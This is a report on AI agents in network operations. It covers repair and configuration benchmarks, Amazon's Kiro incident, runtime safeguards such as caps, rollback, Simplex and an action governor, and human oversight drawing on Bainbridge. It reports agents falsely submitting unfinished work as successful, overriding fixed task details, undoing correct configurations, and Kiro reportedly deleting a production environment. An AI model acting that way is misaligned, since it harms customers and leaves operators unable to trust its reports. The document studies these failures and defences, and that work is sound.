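| Qwen3.5-9B | Agent with verifier and all information supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% |

The verifier made both models safer, but GPT-5 mini also completed fewer repairs, perhaps because it became more cautious. Supplying all the information at the start improved GPT-5 mini's results but worsened those of the smaller Qwen model, which processed such long input poorly.

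Some new damage remained even though the agents could call the verifier at any time. They used it only two or three times per problem, and when they ran out of steps, the test accepted the files as they were. A verifier therefore protects a network better if it can block changes than if agents can merely choose to consult it.

The verifier also checked the agents' work against a complete list of correct properties, which an operator might not have. The researchers had extracted the list from the network before they broke it. An operator could extract one from an earlier configuration, but any mistakes in that configuration would then count as correct.

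Giving GPT-5 mini tools raised its cost per problem from about 2 cents to 5 cents with the verifier and 9 cents without it, an increase too small to matter in an outage. There appear to be no published results for the same setup with GPT-5.2, the best model in the original test, or with any newer model.

### NetConfArena: agents on emulated routers

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran manufacturers' router software in an emulator, so agents typed real commands and received real error messages, whereas Cornetto computes how a network would behave. Most of the tasks were new configurations rather than repairs. The researchers wrote 96 task templates and made five versions of each, with different addresses, names and other details. They tested four models on all 480 tasks, each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. That made 3,840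 runs, each limited to 20 turns.

Hidden tests then checked the network's behaviour, and an agent passed only if it satisfied all of them.

| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

One successful run shows how an agent can use several turns to correct its mistakes. It had to steer traffic among four routers according to three goals. On its third turn it entered a command in the wrong place, and the router rejected it, which was easy to fix. On the fifth turn the router accepted a command for the third goal, but the command silently replaced the setting for the first goal, because both used the same connection in the same direction. The agent discovered this only when it looked up the resulting routes. It then restored the first goal's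 setting, moved the third goal's setting to a different router, and finished on turn 19, just within the limit.

The test would have recorded a failure if it had ended with the agent's first attempt at the three goals, and it would have missed the more serious mistake if it had checked only whether routers accepted the commands. More than half of the DeepSeek agents' actions were checks of this kind, while Qwen3-8B used far more of its actions to change settings.

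Several turns also exposed failures that have little to do with knowledge of networks. Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

- The agent didn't know the right command or mechanism.
- It kept checking the network without making progress.
- It gave up after an unexpected response.
- It changed something that the task had fixed, such as replacing the addresses it had to use with a scheme of its own.

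DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with thinking on, largely because it gave up. It sometimes sent several commands at once, which the interface didn't allow, and after the error message it submitted the task with nothing changed. An operator could easily mistake such a run for a completed one.

False reports of success are especially dangerous because nobody investigates them. Qwen3-32B with thinking on wrongly submitted its work as finished in 40% of all runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking off did so in 3.3% of all runs, which was about one in 23 of the runs it submitted.

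Comparing the five versions of each template also shows how unpredictable the agents are. In the median setup, 57% of the variation in scores was between versions of the same task, which differed only in details such as addresses. The researchers didn't repeat identical tasks, so some of this variation may come from randomness in the models' output rather than from the changed details. Either way, an agent that has handled a fault correctly once may fail on the next router with the same fault.

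The DeepSeek model's 85.2% pass rate on NetConfArena can't be compared directly with the result for GPT-5.2, which fully repaired 25.5% of Cornetto's networks. NetConfArena's networks are small, and its agents could check their work. Its tests also mainly check for the behaviour the task requires, so an agent could pass while leaking routes to a neighbour or cutting off something outside the task. Cornetto would count either as a failure. There appear to be no NetConfArena results for late-2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

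### NetAgentBench: agents that destroy their own progress

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) let agents work much longer, for up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per run. The tasks ranged from basic routing among four routers to repairing filters on connections between companies. The table shows the results of 75 runs per model.

| Model | Full success | Runs with a "meltdown" | Average turns |
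|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 12.0% | 29.3% | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 6.7% | 21.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.3% | 24.0% | 6.3 |

GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of runs on the basic task but only 13.3% at the intermediate level and 16.7% at the expert level. These are small samples. The paper describes 25 repeats per task, but its percentages fit 15 repeats of each of five tasks, which would mean GPT-5 succeeded in 9 of 15, 4 of 30 and 5 of 30 runs.

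A "meltdown" is any of five patterns: the same command four times in a row, three destructive commands within five, ten consecutive commands that only inspect the network, more than 25 turns with almost no progress, or submission with a score below 30%. This definition is fairly broad, since ten careful inspections could be good practice on an unfamiliar network, and a submission with a very low score is just a failed run. GPT-5's high meltdown rate also partly reflects its persistence, whereas Llama-3.3 usually stopped before it had time to do much damage.

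More worryingly, agents undid work that was already correct. On tasks using OSPF, a protocol routers use to share a map of their links, all four models got about a quarter of the required properties working and then began to lose them. OSPF settings depend on one another, so an early mistake makes later checks fail, and an agent may respond by deleting parts that were fine. A test that grades a single answer can't reveal this because there is no earlier progress to undo. On a live network, an agent left to keep trying could turn a partial outage into a complete one.

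*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) later tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, in the same environment. The model reached the intended state in 32 of 45 runs (71%). This result doesn't show how much models have improved, because the researchers wrote their own tasks and gave each router a separate agent under a coordinator. There appear to be no results for newer models on the original tasks.

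The same experiments tested whether an AI model can check another agent's work. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each reviewed 24 files of evidence that the researchers had spoiled, for instance by including an outdated reading or one that a later reading contradicted. Both models accepted all 24, so an operator shouldn't assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. A short set of fixed rules rejected all 24, but the researchers had written the rules for exactly those defects.

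### From test networks to live ones

Every case in these repair tests contained a fault, but real operations centres also receive complaints about networks that are working properly. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) included 72 cases in which a customer reported a fault that didn't exist. It tested three agents: SADE, designed for network troubleshooting; a simpler ReAct agent; and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

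All three did very well when the report was accurate, and they usually coped when it named the wrong device. But on healthy networks they tended to keep looking until they found something harmless and called it the fault. SADE diagnosed a fault in 24% of the healthy networks and Claude Code in 11%. Vague reports misled the agents more than confident ones did, because the vague reports contained fewer details to check.

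Suppose an operations centre receives 1,000 reports a month and 400 of them concern healthy networks. At these rates, SADE would wrongly diagnose a fault in 96 of those 400 cases and Claude Code in 44. Each false diagnosis wastes an engineer's time if the agent only advises, and may lead to a change on working equipment if the agent can also make repairs.

Test networks also differ from live ones in ways that make agents look better. Nobody else is changing the network at the same time, and no customers lose service while an agent experiments. The emulated networks are mostly small. *CTBench* (2026), a test built on more realistic telecoms faults, found agents "far from reliable" at troubleshooting, but it replays recorded equipment responses, so agents can't change anything and the test doesn't cover repair.

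Other differences put the agents at a disadvantage in the tests. An operator could give them its own manuals, records of past faults and more than 20 or 30 steps. The benchmarks also don't report how experienced engineers would do on the same problems. Human employees misconfigured AT&T's network element and skipped the review, so an agent could be an improvement without being perfect. An operator needs to know how often agents and engineers each make mistakes and how far those mistakes spread. These tests only partly measure how often mistakes happen, and they don't measure how far they spread.

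### The Kiro incident at Amazon

There is little public evidence from production. The best-documented case involves a cloud service rather than a network, and AWS, which runs the service, disputes that AI caused the problem. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions.

The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times, as cited by GeekWire. Four people familiar with it told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did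 not.

Amazon confirms the interruption but attributes it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Stack reports that Amazon told the press the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that the interruption hadn't affected computing, storage or databases and that no customer had enquired about it. Its public statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, so the account of the deletion comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

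The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December incident are more compatible than the argument over blame suggests. Excessive permissions explain how a tool could delete a working environment, but not why it would do so. An engineer with the same permissions could have given the same command, though one who understood the service would probably have tried a smaller fix first. Amazon says Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but this protects a service only if the person authorising the action understands what it will do. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

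## Safeguards that limit what automation can do

Narrower permissions could have limited the damage in Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption, whether a person or an AI agent made the mistake. Most safeguards for automated networks follow the same reasoning. Engineers can't list every wrong action software might take, but they can restrict what it may access, how fast it may act and how long its changes last.

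### Narrow permissions and trial runs

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. NGMN wants an AI agent's access to begin just before a task and expire soon afterwards. An agent that may only tilt antennas can't delete a router's settings, even if it makes a bad decision. But least privilege doesn't prevent a program from misusing a permission it needs. Google's maintenance software needed permission to stop jobs, and AWS's Enactors needed permission to delete old plans. Short-lived access can also expire during a repair, which then stalls if the system that renews access has failed too.

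Testing changes on a digital twin, a software model of the network like Elisa's, can catch some harmful uses of legitimate permissions before they affect customers.

*Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, and Outshift, a unit of the equipment maker Cisco. Swisscom had caused an outage with a routine change meant to improve routing. Routers compare routes using a number called a metric. The change failed to copy this number from one part of the network to another, so packets travelled in a circle. Swisscom had tested the change in a physical laboratory, but not its indirect effect on another service.

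In a four-month trial, the team built a twin from Swisscom's production data and gave AI agents the same change to check. One agent traced the equipment and services that the change could affect, another planned tests for those risks, and a third ran the tests using network verification software. The faulty change failed the tests, as it should have, and the corrected version passed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the team already knew about the fault and both companies had an interest in success. Carofiglio and colleagues also don't report how often the system would reject a harmless change.

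A twin can reproduce only what its builders include. To predict the AWS outage, for example, it would have needed to reproduce the timing of the Enactors. Belter and Głąbowski add that a twin estimates what an action will do but doesn't determine whether it should go ahead. The operator must still decide how much predicted harm is acceptable.

### Changing a few devices first

In a staged rollout, software changes a few devices, checks that they still work and then moves on to a larger group. A fault that immediately breaks every device that gets the change harms only the first group, but a rarer fault can easily get through. If a change breaks one device in 200, a first group of ten has a 95% chance of showing no problem, and even a group of 100 has a 61% chance.

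Some faults also appear only when something triggers them. The limits on Optus's routers did no harm until too many routes arrived, so waiting a few days between groups probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The harm may also appear outside the devices that changed. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines the major outages in a large cloud provider's long-distance network from 2019 to 2024. Before one of them, engineers had updated only some of the programs that turn routers' reports into regional maps of the network. The new version sometimes didn't wait for every router to answer. Another program joined the regional maps into a global one that lacked about a third of the available capacity. The central controller routed the traffic over the rest, which caused congestion. Updating only some of the programs didn't contain the harm, because they all supplied the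 same controller.

### What a cap saves and what it costs

A limit on rate or share caps the amount of equipment that software may change, even if every change looks justified. For example, a hypothetical network spreads its traffic over 400 load balancers and needs 300 of them. Without a cap, a fault in the automation would remove all 400 from service within a minute, and people would notice only after seven minutes. With a cap of 5% in any ten minutes, the software could remove only 20 before people noticed.

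| Minutes after the fault begins | Left in service without the cap | Left in service with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 380 |
| 7 (people notice) | 0 | 380 |
| 10 | 0 | 360 |
| 40 | 0 | 300 |
| 50 | 0 | 280 |
| 76 | 0 | 240 |

Without the cap, customers have had no service for six minutes before anyone notices the problem. The cap keeps full service running until minute 50, which gives engineers 43 minutes after noticing the problem to halt the software. That may not be enough, since Google's engineers needed 76 minutes in 2019. By then, the remaining load balancers could carry only 80% of the traffic, assuming that none failed under the extra load.

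A cap of 20 load balancers removed every ten minutes only slows the fault down. To stop it, the operator could also require a person's approval before the total falls below a set number, such as 320. The software should raise an alarm whenever it reaches the cap, because losing 20 load balancers out of 400 may otherwise go unnoticed. The ten minutes must be a rolling period. If the count restarted at 9:00, 9:10 and so on, the software could remove 20 load balancers at 9:09 and another 20 a minute later.

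The same cap can delay a repair. Suppose a power failure kills 100 of the 400 load balancers, and the software has to remove them so that traffic goes only to working ones. This would take seconds without the cap, but the cap lets the software remove only 20 immediately and 20 more every ten minutes, so it finishes after 40 minutes. In the first ten minutes, 21% of requests still go to failed load balancers, and the share then falls in steps to 17%, 12% and 6%. Over the 40 minutes, customers lose as much traffic as they would in a total outage of 5.6 minutes.

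The cap's value depends on how often each event happens. If a runaway fault causes an hour's total outage without the cap and none with it, the cap does more good than harm as long as there are fewer than about 11 such rescues for every runaway fault.

An operator could exempt dead equipment from the cap, but the software would need a reliable way to tell which equipment is dead. In October 2025, AWS's health checks marked working load balancers as failed. An exemption based on those checks would have lifted the cap just when AWS needed it. A separate signal, such as a power alarm from the site, would be safer.

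### Changes that rollback can't undo

In automatic rollback, software saves the old settings before a change, monitors the service afterwards and restores the old ones if service gets worse. On some routers, engineers can also set a timer that restores the old settings unless someone confirms the new ones. This is useful when an engineer's mistake cuts off their own access to the router.

Rollback works well for a setting such as transmit power, although customers may have poor service until the software detects the problem. It works less well when the effects outlast the setting. AT&T's engineers restored their network's earlier settings in about two hours, but full service took at least 12 hours to return because phones overwhelmed the registration systems. Rollback also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as failed emergency calls. And it depends on keeping the earlier version,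 so AWS's software couldn't return to a plan that it had deleted.

Software can make some of these actions reversible by delaying the permanent step. For example, it could mark an old plan as unused and delete it a day later. An operator needs to set stricter limits in advance on actions that remain irreversible.

Rollback can also conflict with later changes. Suppose software lowers cell A's power, raises cell B's power to cover the gap, and then rolls A back to its old setting. Both cells then transmit strongly and interfere with each other. Each setting was reasonable when the software chose it, but the two had never been used together.

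### The Simplex architecture

Permissions and caps apply whether or not an action is dangerous at that moment. Runtime assurance uses an independent check that monitors a more complex controller while the system runs and blocks or replaces only its unsafe actions.

Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to work on testing new controllers safely and updating control systems while they run. The architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but has no guarantee of safety, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge while conditions are safe and otherwise switches to the simple one.

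The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to match the complex one's abilities, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. A second copy of the complex controller would be a poor substitute because it could have the same design fault, which is the reason *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives for pairing different designs. AWS's three identical Enactors had this weakness, since none of them could handle a missing plan.

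The hardest part is deciding when to switch to the simple controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching rule requires knowing the conditions from which that controller can still recover. If the monitor switches too late, even a perfect simple controller will fail.

The sleeping-cell example shows how much this can reduce the benefit of automation. Suppose a learned program decides when cell B sleeps, and the simple controller keeps both cells awake. The monitor checks every five minutes and B takes two minutes to wake, so demand can rise for seven minutes before B helps. While the street party gathered and B was asleep, demand rose by as much as 9 points a minute. At that rate, it would rise 63 points in seven minutes. The monitor would therefore have to wake B whenever cell A's load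 was above 37%, instead of the original 70%. To prevent flapping, B could then sleep only when each cell was less than about 18% full. Callers would be safer, but the operator would save much less electricity, and a crowd that gathered faster could still overload cell A.

### Why networks are harder to protect this way

Keeping both cells awake is a good safe state because its only downside is the electricity used. Many parts of a network have no such harmless state. For example, Optus's routers disconnected as a built-in safeguard, and AT&T's protect mode cut off every customer. Failing static, which means continuing to run on the last known configuration, is often better, but only for a limited time.

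When a network has many controllers, their safe states can also conflict. For example, if a power cut leaves a mobile site running on batteries, one safety program might switch cells off so that the batteries last for emergency calls, while another detects overload and switches every cell on. The site could fail when both take over, even if engineers had verified each program separately.

Belter and Głąbowski describe a distributed form of Simplex in which each controller has its own local check, and the checks together keep the whole system safe. In a telecoms network, however, a radio controller may act within milliseconds while another program takes minutes or hours to decide where to run a service. The radio controller's local check may not have time to retrieve the slower program's plans.

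A monitor can compare a cell's load with a numerical limit, but there may be no such limit for a command to delete a group of servers, which is harmless if the servers are unused and disastrous if customers depend on them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws this distinction between controllers with formal limits and AI agents that propose changes to infrastructure. The check it proposes can enforce an approval procedure for an agent's changes, but the judgement that a change is safe remains probabilistic.

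### A governor between the planner and the network

An operator can avoid part of this problem by letting an AI agent choose only from a short list of actions. In *Autonomy in Check*, Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built such a system for security at the edge of a network, close to its users. In one of their examples, medical alarms in a hospital ward share a network with routine data, and software may need to slow or isolate a suspicious device without delaying an alarm.

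A planner, which can be a set of rules or a language model, proposes one of six actions: monitoring traffic, limiting its rate, sending it for closer inspection, isolating non-critical devices, asking a person for approval or rolling back to the last approved state. A separate program called the governor applies five fixed checks to each proposal and issues a signed receipt if it passes. Only a third program can change the network's settings. It acts only on a valid receipt and keeps a log.

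The table shows the checks and how many of a language model's proposals each one rejected in normal operation.

| Check | What it rejects | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Unknown actions and impossible values, such as a rate limit of zero | 19 |
| Protected traffic | Restrictions on urgent traffic, such as alarms | 5 |
| Spare capacity | Actions that leave too little bandwidth for urgent traffic | 0 |
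| Cooldown | A second change to the same traffic within half a second | 0 |
| Proportion | Actions too drastic for the measured threat | 14 |

For the last check, each action has an impact score, from 0 for monitoring to 4 for isolation. The governor allows an action only if its score is no higher than this limit:

limit = the larger of 1 and 4 × *s* × *c*

Here *s* is the measured severity of the threat, from 0 to 1. The factor *c* is 1 while uncertainty about the measurements is at most 0.5, and then falls steadily to 0 as uncertainty rises to 1. When severity is 0.8 and uncertainty is low, the limit is 3.2, so the planner may limit the rate (impact 2) or request closer inspection (3) but may not isolate devices. If uncertainty rises to 0.75, the limit drops to 1.6 and the planner may only monitor, ask a person or roll back.

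The researchers tested the system with one Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and three simple devices connected to a university's 5G test network. The language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, made 473 decisions, but 422 of them were not usable commands. Of the other 51, the governor rejected 38 and allowed 13. That high rejection rate is probably more typical of a small, old model than of the best current ones, but the governor would treat a better model's mistakes the same way.

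In another test, a program sent commands at twice the rate the cooldown allowed, to make the network switch back and forth. The governor blocked 149 of the 300 commands (49.7%), almost exactly the expected half. In every scenario, 99% of its decisions took less than 130 microseconds.

No alarm messages went missing during the half-hour runs in normal conditions, with or without the governor. The governor therefore didn't obstruct the alarms, but these runs don't show whether it protected them. Traffic never came close enough to capacity to test the spare-capacity check. After an approved change, the new settings needed an average of 2.6 milliseconds to take full effect, and some unwanted traffic got through during that time.

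A longer cooldown makes forced switching harder but slows the response to real changes, the same compromise as with the cap on load balancers. Ahmad and colleagues left open how several governors in a larger network would coordinate their cooldowns.

A more basic limitation is that the governor can reject an action but can't make the planner take one. If false measurements hide an attack, severity looks low, and the governor may reject the isolation the network needs. When the researchers interfered with the planner's information, uncertainty rose to 0.6, which reduces the permitted impact by only a fifth under the formula.

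### A loop is only as sound as its telemetry

Rollback, runtime assurance and the governor all react to measurements, so false telemetry can disable them or trigger them at the wrong time. In Krentsel and colleagues' study, more than a third of major outages began with a controller receiving inaccurate information about the network. In one case, a fault made routers send duplicate messages that wrongly reported no incoming packets, so the control software treated working connections as broken and moved traffic away from them.

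The operator already had checks for impossible values, but they missed the inputs that caused these outages. For example, software checked that no metropolitan area had lost all its routers. One faulty map passed because it left out many, but not all, of the routers in several areas. Stricter checks might have rejected accurate reports during a real disaster.

Krentsel and colleagues' CrossCheck system compares measurements that should agree, such as the number of bytes leaving one end of a link and the number arriving at the other. If a single counter is wrong, only nearby measurements disagree, and the system can estimate the correct value from the other measurements, whereas if the controller's estimate of demand is wrong, measurements disagree all along the affected routes. The same idea could expose the stuck counter in the sleeping-cell example, because the cable serving cell A would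 carry far more traffic than a reading of 20% implied.

The researchers ran CrossCheck for four weeks on data from the live network. It detected the one known case of incorrect input, in which a software error doubled all the demand figures in a copy of the database for most of three days. It raised no false alarms, which matters because controllers make decisions every few minutes. At one decision every five minutes, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce almost three a day.

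In simulations where errors only removed demand, it detected every case in which the demand figures were wrong by 5% or more in total. It raised no false alarms with up to 30% of the counters missing. It did less well on small networks, which have fewer measurements to compare, and began to raise false alarms when more than 4% of routers failed to report their forwarding rules.

Someone may also falsify telemetry. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (2026), a study rather than a binding specification, examines what tampering could do at each stage of a closed loop.

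| Stage | What someone might falsify | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measurements or logs | The loop takes a wrong action, or an attack stays hidden |
| Analysis | Results, or the conditions that the loop watches for | Abnormal events never reach the decision stage |
| Decision | Training data or assessments of an AI model | The model makes wrong decisions later |
| Execution | Lists of equipment and services | The loop uses the wrong resources |

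For instance, a false fault report could lead a loop to assign spare equipment to a problem that doesn't exist, until too little remained for real customers. False telemetry can also mislead AI agents. Ahmad and colleagues warn that an agent may then propose a valid command that is wrong for the network's actual state.

ETSI's main remedies are strict access control and integrity protection, which shows whether someone has altered the data. These make tampering harder, but they can't detect data that was wrong when it was sent, such as an incorrect number from a broken counter. An operator therefore also needs comparisons like CrossCheck's.

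### Scoring how far to trust a source

ETSI also proposes giving each closed loop a trust score based on its recent behaviour. In its example, one loop scores 40 out of 100 after three anomaly alerts in a day, slow responses and a known security flaw. Another scores 90, with no security breaches and 95% uptime. The superior loop isolates the first and lets the second route traffic. A score of 90 is rather generous for 95% uptime, which means an average of 72 minutes out of service a day. Isolating a loop also forces another to take over its work.

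*Context-Aware Trust Management for Autonomous Networks* (Cho, Abdelrazek and El Malki, 2026) proposes scoring each interface or service of a network function separately, so that an operator could restrict a suspicious service without shutting down the rest. Each score is a weighted average of security measures, such as the share of systems with current patches and the number of known vulnerabilities.

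An average can hide a serious weakness. If three equally weighted measures score 1 and a fourth scores 0.1, the average is 0.78, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. Cho and colleagues also let the threshold move. If a function's current and past scores are both too low, the threshold falls by a small step, which can keep a critical function running while engineers repair it. But if a function scores 0.5 every time, the threshold starts at 0.7 and each step is 0.05, the function passes after four steps without having improved. An operator would need to set a minimum threshold.

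### What the industry asked for in 2026

NGMN's August 2026 report treats controls like these as conditions for letting AI agents run live mobile networks. Each agent would have a permanent identity so that engineers can later find out which agent did what. Software would check the requests an agent receives and the commands it issues. It would also monitor the agent at work, contain abnormal behaviour and roll back changes. Agents would begin under supervision and gain more freedom as their record improved. However, an agent that keeps learning may no longer pass the tests it passed before deployment.

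NGMN also wants a kill switch that stops an agent in an orderly way, protecting the live network and saving the logs. A person or an automatic limit could trigger it. An automatic trigger needs careful testing because it is another protective shutdown, and if it stopped every agent at once, the network could lose software it relies on.

TM Forum supported a project with similar aims. Its system admits only approved agents, checks their actions against the operator's rules, and records what they did. The project team demonstrated the system at an industry conference in 2026 but reported no results from a live network.

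Operators may have done more than they have published. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, two project leads from the NGMN alliance called agent identities essential when several agents work on a live network. They also said the alliance doesn't know how widely operators have introduced these identities.

Google and AWS have adopted conventional limits on how much their automation can remove. The newer proposals have had much less realistic tests.

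| Proposal | Most realistic test reported |
|---|---|
| CrossCheck | Four weeks of data from a live network, without control over it |
| Swisscom and Cisco's agents with a digital twin | One past outage, replayed on a model of the network |
| The governor | Four small devices on a university's 5G test network |
| TM Forum's controls for agents | A conference demonstration |
| Trust scores from ETSI and from Cho and colleagues | None |
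| Belter and Głąbowski's runtime assurance for several controllers | None |

Only CrossCheck has been tested on a live commercial network. The network was too important to risk on a prototype, so the researchers kept CrossCheck out of the control path and it couldn't block anything. The test shows that CrossCheck can recognise a bad input, but not how the network would behave if CrossCheck rejected a good one during an emergency.

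## Human oversight in practice and in law

Several of these safeguards rely on a person. The governor can request approval, someone can trigger NGMN's kill switch, and an operator can require consent before software removes too much equipment. How much that person contributes depends on when the software involves them, how long they have to respond, and whether they still know how the network works.

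### Approving, watching and setting policy

Ericsson expects people to move from operating networks to supervising the software that operates them. They might approve its actions, monitor it while it acts, or set its goals and decide which matter most.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Accepts or rejects a proposed change | Rare changes that could affect much of the network | Thousands of changes a day, or faults that need an answer in seconds |
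| Watching with the power to stop | Halts software that is doing harm | Harm that builds up over minutes or hours | Harm that is complete before anyone understands it |
| Setting policy in advance | Chooses goals, limits and forbidden actions | Decisions at any speed, because software enforces the policy | Situations the policy's authors didn't consider |

AT&T's outage developed too fast for anyone monitoring the network to stop it, but a reviewer could have prevented it beforehand. Human monitoring did help during the AWS outage, but engineers took four hours to switch off the failover that was cutting customers' connections.

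Software applies a policy at its own speed, even when the policy is bad. The route limit on Optus's routers was in effect a policy, and the engineers on duty didn't know it existed.

Besides supplying knowledge that the telemetry lacks, people have to decide whose service matters most when the network can't carry all the traffic. Software can apply that decision, but people shouldn't leave the decision to a supplier's default setting.

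### 250 hours of review a day

If software proposes 3,000 actions a day and an engineer needs five minutes to check each one, the checks take 250 hours a day, enough work for about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. If each person works 220 days a year, the operator has to employ about 52 people to cover every day of the year. Elisa reported 51,000 automated actions a day in 2021. Checking those at the same rate would take 531 reviewers every day, over five times the number of developers who build and maintain Elisa's automation.

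These averages also understate the review workload in the worst hours. A storm might produce 500 proposals in an hour, which would take 42 hours of engineer time to review. With ten engineers on duty, the last repair would wait about four hours for approval.

If the operator allowed 30 seconds to review each action instead of five minutes, three people could do the job. Their approval would be nominal, though, because they could check little more than whether a command named the right device.

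The alternative is to have people review only some actions, as Deutsche Telekom does by reserving human approval for critical changes. If 2% of the 3,000 actions go to a person, review takes five hours a day. Engineers could test the rule that selects the 2% by checking a random 1% of the other actions afterwards, which would take another two and a half hours a day. But if one in 1,000 of those other actions were harmful, the engineers would find a harmful one only about once a month.

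Even full review might catch fewer harmful actions than its cost suggests, because people are poor at spotting rare problems. Each of the 31 reviewers would check 96 actions per shift. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer would see one about every ten shifts and would be right to approve everything else.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation can leave human operators poorly prepared to intervene. It discusses industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process partly because they regard its operators as unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators therefore keep the rarest and hardest cases and lose the routine work that would have prepared them.

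Bainbridge describes several things that a person needs in order to take over:

- **Practice.** An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has spent years only monitoring may have become a beginner again.
- **Knowledge that comes to mind quickly.** People recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
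- **A picture of the present situation.** Plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in suddenly has to act on very little information.

An engineer whose phone rings at three in the morning lacks that picture, and may lack the other two as well.

According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making staff write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

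The person also has no good way to judge the software's decisions. If the operator installed it because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster, nobody can check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge calls such checking "an impossible task". She argues that software under detailed human supervision must use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even if others would be more efficient. Ericsson proposes having the software explain the actions it recommends. That should help, but an explanation takes time to read, and a fluent one may be wrong.

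Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a control loop keeps moving traffic away from a deteriorating link, customers notice nothing while the spare capacity shrinks. When that capacity runs out, a person takes over a network that is already in trouble. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge proposed giving staff a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than set responses. Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

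Elisa's engineers learned how the radio network failed by repairing it by hand, then wrote the repairs into software. Bainbridge had warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. An operator like Elisa could face the same problem. Automation brings immediate benefits, but the loss of skill may take a decade or more to show.

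### Evidence since 1983

Researchers appear not to have measured skill loss among network operations staff, so the nearest evidence comes from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hands-on flying skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

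Pilots' manual skills held up better than Bainbridge expected, but the findings support her concern about mental skills. That concern matters more for networks, because diagnosing a fault is almost entirely mental work. Pilots also train regularly in simulators, which many network engineers may not.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested over-trust in automation by giving students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, they missed it far more often than students who had no aid and had to watch the instruments. The size of the effect may be different for trained staff in an operations centre.

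The title of *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) indicates that engineers haven't found a general solution. Alerts also achieve little by themselves. In Optus's September 2025 outage, staff received early warnings and barely looked at them, though their reasons may have had nothing to do with trust in automation.

### People cause outages too

None of this shows that a network would be safer if people ran it. AT&T's outage began with a human error and a skipped review. In its 2024 notice on good practice, the FCC linked several recent outages to a lack of peer or management review, which had let errors pass from development into the live network. These outages also support human oversight, because the missing safeguard was review by a second person.

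Some faults also develop too quickly for anyone to respond, as Bainbridge accepted. She argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For slower failures, well-practised people can gain time.

Extra checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's.

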